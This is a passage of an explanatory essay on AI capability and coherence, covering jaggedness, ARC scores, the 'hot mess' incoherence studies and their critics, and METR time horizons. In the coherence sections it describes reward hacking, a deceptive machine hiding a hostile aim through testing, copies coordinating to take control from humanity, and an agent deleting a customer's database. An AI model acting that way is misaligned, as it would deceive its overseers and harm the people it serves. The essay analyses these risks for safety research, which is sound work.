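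### Brittleness, jaggedness and common sense

Critics of AI often run together three weaknesses that need different evidence.

A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when a situation differs slightly from familiar ones. Melanie Mitchell's December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes an image classifier with suspiciously good results. Its developer discovered that it was classifying images by how long each file took to open. This worked because different kinds of images were stored in databases with slightly different speeds. If he had copied the images to a single disk, the program would presumably have failed.

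Jagged capability is superhuman or expert skill at some tasks alongside failure at tasks that people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes today's leading models this way. An older example is ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 Go professionals. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), the program also often mishandled ladders, a pattern of repeated chasing moves that novices learn.

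Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people rely on without stating it. In an article that Omelanuk (2026) reposted as *NY Times on AI*, the journalist Cade Metz describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. That would be good advice for almost any other errand of that distance, but he needed to have the car at the shop.

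A pocket calculator is extremely jagged because it can do only sums, but it is not brittle at all because it does them perfectly every day. The image classifier was brittle even if it was never given a second task. To show that a system is brittle, a researcher has to change the situation and measure whether the score drops. To show that it is jagged, they have to compare its performance on different tasks. A single funny answer is not enough to show either. The car question is also close to a trick question, and the Anne problem shows that most people get some trick questions wrong.

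### What four critics claim

In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell (2026) points out that people who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, but that AI lacks this link. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

In her column for Quanta Magazine, she wrote that most thought experiments in which a superintelligence wrecks the world involve a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense and has no goal until humans insert one. She found nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that intelligence could work like this. In people, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a social setting. She thought it more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop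 its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If present systems are jagged, a machine can have expert skill without the common sense that goes with it in people. Mitchell could answer that a jagged system is not generally intelligent, and that a truly general one would have common sense. That answer is consistent, but it does not settle how powerful a system could become while still jagged.

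The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases like those they were trained on but unreliably beyond them. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 1010 copied as 1010 and 0100 as 0100 expect 1111 to be copied as 1111. The network had not been trained on any number ending in 1, and it tended to change the final 1 to a 0. It had learned a pattern that fitted every training example but was not the rule "copy the input".

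Marcus saw the same fault in much larger systems in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They asked language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed with more, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Marcus thought it damning that they failed at a puzzle that bright children and very old computer programs can solve.

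The collapse looks less dramatic given how many moves the puzzle requires. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right and never corrects a mistake would solve the eight-disc puzzle 77 per cent of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36 per cent. Critics of the study also pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. A person who understood the procedure would probably write a program instead of listing a thousand moves, and language models can do that too if they have the tools.

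Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the same arithmetic against language models in general, which produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens avoids such errors with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. But models that reason at length now often notice a mistake and go back. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). That would have been very unlikely if errors accumulated as the formula assumes.

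LeCun mainly argues that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, as much as all the text a large language model learns from. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text. He thinks machines need to learn from video and experience to predict what their actions will do. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. In September 2026, he told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

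François Chollet, also an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. KataGo illustrates the difference between skill and intelligence in this sense. Its training took the equivalent of more than 40 years on a single powerful processor, and it still did not adapt to a shape that novices can learn to handle in a few minutes.

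### The ARC record

Chollet's claim is the easiest to test because he built a test for it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The first version has puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape, or to extend each line until it hits a wall. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers should not help much.

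ARC-AGI-2 uses harder grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and the score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Humans can solve all of the games.

| Test | Earlier language-model score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
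| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026, by OpenAI's own table) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (at its release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, obtained the 62.7 per cent figure using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and handles what it can remember. On the same day it also tested Astra on a second harness, with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The standard figure is the right one for comparing models. The higher score suggests that much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep track of a long game, and that it could otherwise work out the rules.

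These results show that systems built around language models can solve puzzles whose rules they have never seen. Chollet himself accepted this as early as December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored over 75 per cent on the first test. He called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also predicted that o3 would still struggle badly with ARC-AGI-2, and he was right for several months.

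One of LeCun's predictions had already failed. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily. His broader claim about human-level intelligence is harder to test with puzzles on a screen, since he is largely concerned with machines that act in the physical world. The writer Cal Newport takes a similar view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he says that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence. No ARC score could disprove that claim.

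Marcus's claim about generalisation has held up better than the table prediction, though not in its strongest form. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, by Anthropic's account, but only 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A person who is good at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles would not be helpless at ARC-AGI-3's games, so this was a striking failure to generalise. Within six months the failure had largely disappeared. In September 2026 Marcus still disputed that Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, and ARC Prize does not claim that it does.

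Models can also reach correct answers by different rules from the ones people use. In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and others gave models a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 was about as accurate as people. But its rules relied more often on accidental features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, while people described shapes and positions. A rule based on those numbers fails if someone renumbers the colours, so some of the apparent adaptation was brittle.

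Chollet's point about efficiency also still holds. People solve these puzzles with little or no practice, whereas developers can generate any number of similar ones to train a model on. The hidden test puzzles are new to the model, but it may already have trained on many of the same type.

### Whether the gaps close or move

ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, which is partly why scores on each new ARC test began near zero. Those low first scores don't by themselves show that jaggedness never shrinks and only moves to new tasks.

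Suppose a system fails at 200 of 1,000 kinds of task that are easy for people. A designer who picks 50 of those 200 will have a test on which the system scores zero. If the system fails at only 60 a year later, the designer can pick 50 of those and the score will still be zero, even though the failure rate on easy tasks has fallen from 20 per cent to 6. Researchers would need to follow the same broad sample of tasks over time to tell whether jaggedness is shrinking. Morris and colleagues propose measuring jaggedness directly, with a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

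How long a test stays hard for AI is better evidence than the first score on it. The first ARC puzzles stayed hard for about five years and ARC-AGI-2 for well under two, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60 per cent within six months. In 2024 Chollet proposed that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. People could still create such tasks in early 2026, but the tasks did not stay hard for long. On tasks of this sort, the gaps between people and AI appear to be shrinking as well as moving to new tasks.

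This progress may not extend to flaws that an opponent has to search for. ARC doesn't choose its puzzles to target any particular model's weaknesses, whereas the Go attacker spent its whole training looking for one program's worst positions. The two kinds of test can give different results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that some programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other but differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so part of that difference may be luck.

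## Whether more capable systems act more coherently

A paperclip maximiser is clever, and it is also consistent, in that everything it does serves the same goal year after year. KataGo's blunders and the students' biases show that some bad mistakes can survive a great deal of ability. They don't show whether a very capable machine's mistakes would all push towards one outcome that nobody wanted or be unrelated to each other. Unrelated mistakes could still do a lot of harm, but the machine would not be pursuing a goal through them.

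### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, hypothesised in *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* (2023) that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The usual argument that AI is dangerous holds that machines much more intelligent than people will be extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal they have. He thinks this argument assumes, without saying so, that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning that its behaviour will fit a single goal far better than the behaviour of any person or institution does.

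He started from people, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet but constantly change their minds and sabotage themselves. Language models looked similar to him. When one did something unexpected, it was almost always doing something poorly thought out rather than pursuing a clear goal of its own, and a small change in the wording of the request or in the random seed would often have changed what it did. He also argued that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so making everything a system does serve one purpose should get harder as the system becomes more intelligent.

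Training does not automatically make a model act coherently. Developers may train it on one well-defined objective, but people then use it for other things, where it is unclear what objective, if any, its behaviour serves.

### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 acquaintances for their opinions. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

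One set of raters judged the intelligence of living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, and another set judged their coherence. Within each of the three groups, the entities rated more intelligent were generally rated less coherent. Raters also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings varied widely.

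The question's wording may be partly responsible, because it described coherence in three ways: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function, how consistent its goals were, and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat fits the first description very well, since one short rule covers everything it does, and it has few opportunities to undermine itself. People would call a man muddled if he left a window open with the heating on, but they wouldn't say that of a thermostat heating the same room.

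Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and cautioned that its raters were few and had similar backgrounds. They may have mistaken plans they did not understand for incoherence, in which case crows could be as coherent as sea anemones but harder to follow. The trend might also reverse if an entity were intelligent enough to examine its own behaviour and make it more consistent. He suggested watching for that reversal as a warning sign.

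His most important caveat is that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He treats effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one system has 100 units of capability and applies 80 per cent of them coherently, which gives an effectiveness of 80. If its successor has 1,000 units and applies only 30 per cent coherently, its effectiveness is 300, nearly four times as high. So even if the hypothesis is true, smarter machines will not necessarily be less effective at achieving their goals.

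### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the team. They borrowed a standard distinction from statistics. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has a bias, while a scale that is sometimes 50 grams too high and sometimes 50 grams too low has variance. For suitable measures of error, the two parts add up:

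error = bias² + variance

The team defined error incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction. They likened failures that come mostly from bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and those that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents.

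An experiment with an agent that learned to play a platform game illustrates a biased failure. The developers wanted the agent to collect a coin, but during training it apparently learned to travel to the right instead. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent runs competently to the wrong place rather than moving erratically.

Hägele and colleagues estimated variance by asking each trained model the same question at least 30 times, rather than by training a model many times, as statisticians usually do. For the multiple-choice tests, they varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random seed. They did this work in the summer of 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their results describe models that are several generations old.

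The multiple-choice tests were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. For programming, the models worked as agents on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and unit tests (small automatic checks) determined whether their code worked. Other questions covered safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Most of these tasks had a known right answer, because bias can only be measured against one.

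### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

The most consistent result was that, on every task, error incoherence was higher for questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, although the team chose that example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each question at their median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

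The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues also built a small artificial test of goal pursuit. They wrote a program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a smooth mathematical valley, which is much steeper in some directions than in others, and recorded 20,000 of its walks. They then trained networks like those used in language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy its steps. Each trained network took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so an early mistake affected every later step. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias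 shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

This experiment is less relevant to the question about goals than it looks. The networks always took the step they gave the highest probability, so two walks from the same point would be identical. The variance is therefore the scatter of end points from different starting places, not inconsistency between repeated attempts. The small networks' bias also came from a lack of skill, since nothing suggests that they were heading for a different valley.

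Giving the models a larger budget for reasoning made their errors slightly less incoherent, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced incoherence. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. If the error on a single attempt were half bias and half variance, variance would make up only about 3 per cent of the error that remained after averaging 32 attempts.

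Averaging a model's answers over many attempts doesn't help if the model is usually wrong in the same way. It also suits exam questions better than actions, because some actions can't be undone. If an agent deletes a customer's database, 31 other attempts in which it left the database alone won't restore the data.

### Why the measure can rise as a model improves

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *m*. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the squared distance from 1 as the error. The average error is 1 − *m*. The model's average score is *m*, so its squared bias is (1 − *m*)² and its variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Error incoherence is therefore

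*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*) = *m*

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time has an error incoherence of 0.6, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9. The better model has the higher incoherence even though it makes a quarter as many mistakes and switches its answer less often.

Hägele and colleagues used this same measure for programming, where each unit test either passes or fails. With several tests, the result is a weighted average of their values of *m*, with more weight on tests that fail more often. For the multiple-choice questions, the main results used a different loss, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. When a model names only one option, every other option has a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the team replaced zero with a very small number.

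Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what this does. The "average" answer under this loss sits almost entirely on whichever option the model chooses most often. If that option is right, the bias nearly vanishes and all the error counts as variance. The yes-or-no example then looks like this:

| Chance of a right answer | Error incoherence, squared error | Error incoherence, logarithmic loss |
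|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

So the example applies here too, in a more extreme form. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running the original team's code on invented answers to a question with three options. A model that chose the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that chose the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. The calculation is less exact for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because in the main results these models gave a probability for each option. Hägele and colleagues found the same general patterns when those models named a single option, and with other measures of error.

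Over a whole test, the logarithmic measure comes close to a simple fraction. It is the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of attempts that are wrong. Here are two invented models, each of which answers ten questions ten times:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 4 | 1 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 6, with 2 slips each | 9, with 1 slip each |
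| Wrong attempts out of 100 | 52 | 19 |
| Slips among them | 12 | 9 |
| Error incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The larger model slips less often, but its error incoherence is twice as high because most of the consistent errors are gone. An improvement can also lower error incoherence, which would have fallen to zero if the smaller model had stopped slipping and learned nothing new.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures: how widely a model's answers spread, how often two attempts at a question disagree, how often an attempt differs from the model's usual answer, and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the larger models contradicted themselves less even where error incoherence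 went up.

This doesn't make the original figures wrong. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what a model's remaining failures look like, and in the invented case, slips do make up a larger share of the bigger model's failures. But that doesn't show that the bigger model acts less coherently overall.

This criticism applies less to the finding about length. In the experiments, models had lower accuracy and higher error incoherence on the questions they reasoned about for longest. In the yes-or-no example, lower accuracy goes with lower error incoherence, so the arithmetic doesn't explain that result.

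### Disputes over the word and the evidence

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, made the strongest early criticism. It argues that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning, since a broken model that gives the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

One of the researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related, neither of which the team had studied.

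The team then revised the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* to say that models' failures, rather than the models themselves, become more incoherent the longer the models reason. Hägele and colleagues also revised the accompanying blog post. They now call their results "a piece of evidence", not "evidence", that future failures may look like industrial accidents. They added a paragraph on the limits of their method and identified the result about reasoning length as their most robust. Another of the researchers apologised for parts of the original post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The revised abstract still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

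The critic also accuses the team of emphasising model size selectively, because error incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. The researcher who had apologised answered that this depends on how much weight one gives each experiment, and that the survey and the artificial valley both showed the opposite trend. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. The data fit his more modest conclusion that larger models do not consistently make more coherent errors.

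Other readers questioned the result about length. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the question itself could still explain the result. A short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a longer argument can make several plausible, so long attempts would end in more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. The experiment with reasoning budgets also counts against blaming length itself, since error incoherence usually fell slightly when the team gave models larger budgets. Perhaps a model that is already unsure both reasons for longer and gives more varied answers.

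Another objection is that the share of error due to variance does not measure the total amount of error. Suppose a very capable model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9 per cent of its error is variance, but the critic sees no reason to infer from this that the model will not pursue goals contrary to ours. The researcher thought that we would be much better off with such a model, because a goal it had not been trained to pursue would probably differ between copies and over time. This argument uses errors on tests to draw a conclusion about the stability of goals, which needs separate evidence.

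A machine with excellent general abilities and one settled wrong goal could find the best way to reach that goal and would usually take it, so its failures should be consistent. Finding mostly inconsistent failures is therefore weak evidence that present models do not combine such abilities with such a goal.

It is weaker still against deception. A machine that hid a hostile aim during tests would make only ordinary slips in them, so researchers would record nearly all of its error as variance. The researcher replied that a deceptive machine's error counts as bias, because the machine consistently brings about an outcome people don't want. That is correct, but the bias would show up only if the tests included a situation in which the machine acted on its aim.

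Critics also found the premise odd because the industry is competing to build agents that can stay on one task for many hours, and tracks its progress by the length of those tasks. They argued that an agent that keeps losing track of its task will do badly in training and will not sell, so developers select for intelligence and coherence together. The researcher replied that developers work to reduce total error, but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. He expects models to get better at reaching the outcomes they were trained for, and is asking what happens when they fail to reach them.

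He is right that these are separate questions. But an agent that finishes a week's work has kept to one aim for a week, and it could presumably do the same with an aim it had misunderstood or picked up by accident. Its failures might vary from one attempt to another, yet each could still be a long and competent piece of work.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception that narrows their conclusion considerably. A model may have a bias because it fails to learn its training objective, or because the developers chose the wrong objective. The team thinks its own tasks were free of the second problem. They worry that where this problem exists, it will come to dominate as models improve and the other kinds of error shrink. They therefore recommend more research on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

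### Contradictions in newer models

Variation between attempts can have causes other than confusion. A good rock, paper, scissors player chooses moves at random because a predictable player loses. A model's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose which country's citizens to save, and the models tended to favour some nations. When Ariba Khan and colleagues later allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it every time.

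In October 2026, Graham and colleagues published a test designed to exclude these explanations. They wrote 175 short questions that either were high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. The 16 ordinary commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, took an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Each model took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

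Models did much worse when other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of bad examples. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI. Graham and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4.1 of this kind. One, trained to write insecure code, took about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Another, trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked about the model itself.

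This suggests that some of the best-known examples of misaligned models lack a stable character or goal, but it does not show that misalignment generally makes models incoherent. Two of the least consistent models had also become worse at mathematics. Graham and colleagues had trained another pair to give politically slanted answers about economics, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored that pair's consistency.

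The good results for commercial models also have limits. The questions cover much of the same material as the training that developers give these models before release, and the models answered without tools, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after working for hours. Graham and colleagues say that a low score is not proof that a model is coherent.

Research on preferences is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models got larger, a single ranking of outcomes fitted their choices better, which looks like increasing coherence. But in 2026 Elena Ajayi and colleagues found that models at every level of capability often failed a simple check. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman found that the preferences models state do not predict how they behave on real tasks, so a model may state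 its values consistently and still not act on them.

### Which kinds of coherence the danger requires

Error incoherence measures how much a system's failures vary across attempts, but the argument that a system could pursue dangerous goals does not require it to fail the same way every time. An agent might adopt a different wrong aim each time someone starts it, then pursue that aim superbly until someone stops it. Its failures would be almost pure variance, yet each would result from competent planning toward the wrong aim.

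The case also does not require a single fixed utility function. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies to an agent with ten conflicting goals as well as to one with a single goal, because money and computers are useful to both. People have never agreed on one goal, and individuals have conflicting goals of their own, yet humans have driven many other species to extinction. A company may be less single-minded with a hundred thousand people than with ten, but it has far more influence on the world.

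The danger does require a system that can keep to an unwanted aim long enough to carry out a plan, without undoing its own work and despite people's attempts to stop it. How much of this ability it needs depends on the plan. Stealing a password might take an agent a few minutes. Taking control away from humanity would presumably take much longer and involve many copies of the system, which would have to share the aim or at least work for a copy that had it. None of the experiments measured this ability directly, because they compared the results of separate attempts and did not examine whether an agent kept to one purpose within an attempt.

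Differences between attempts matter most for the fear that a system will hide a goal through years of testing and act on it when it has the chance. The goal would have to survive across conversations and through retraining, and copies that started with different aims would find it hard to keep the secret together. Evidence that a model's aims change between attempts would therefore count against this possibility, but a change in its exam mistakes is only weak evidence against it.

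## Reliability and knowing one's own limits

Anyone who gives work to an AI agent needs to know how often it will get a job right and whether they will be able to tell when it hasn't. An agent that fails one time in five can still be useful if it flags the jobs it is unsure about, but if it reports every job with equal confidence, the user has to check them all.

### Time horizons and the choice of bar

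The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts an even chance of success. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

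A 50 per cent success rate is low for most jobs, and models' time horizons are much shorter when a higher rate is required. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. So the model could sometimes finish much longer tasks than its predecessors, but the length of task it could finish reliably had barely increased.

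These two figures are enough to sketch the whole curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR uses a logistic curve based on the logarithm of the human time. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs and *H* the 50 per cent horizon, then

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b* × ln(*H* ÷ *t*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Here *H* is 289 minutes. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so *b* = ln 4 ÷ ln(289 ÷ 27), or about 0.58. A success rate of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, and solving for *t* gives about two minutes.

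| Chance of success | Length of task for a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 min | Illustration |
| 95% | About 2 min | Illustration |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Illustration |

The figures in the last three rows are extrapolated from the curve, so the real ones could be quite different. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. For example, if the automatic checker is wrong on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent scores only 98 per cent.

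A time horizon also combines two kinds of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. The tasks it always failed show the limits of its capability, and only the tasks with mixed results show unreliability, meaning that it sometimes fails at things it can do.

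The required success rate seems to affect the length of the horizon more than how fast it grows. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent, and expects the same at higher rates. In the sketch above, the 95 per cent horizon is about 150 times shorter than the 50 per cent one, a gap of just over seven doublings. If both doubled every four months, the 95 per cent horizon would reach 4 hours 49 minutes about two and a half years after the 50 per cent one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So reliability has been improving along with capability on tidy tasks with a checkable result.

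### The latest horizons and messier work

The estimates have become much less precise as models have improved. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

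The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every assumption it tested about them. The horizons were more sensitive to these assumptions. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

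METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether a test is useful is partly a matter of opinion, and the judges were METR's own employees. But the result fits how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most code and mathematics, and nobody can quickly check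 whether a new line of research was a good choice.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents were finishing, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But the agents still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looked finished sometimes needed a lot of correction.

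In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used such records to estimate 80 per cent horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks in OpenAI's data. On METR's tasks, the 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Much of the gap remains after accounting for this, as Naam calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend exceed the companies' figures by 33 to 41 times. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders assess the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

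### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time, or how much harm its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars to propose twelve measures of agent reliability under four headings.

| Heading | What it covers | How the team tested it |
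|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts go the same way | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Whether small changes upset the agent | Reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats |
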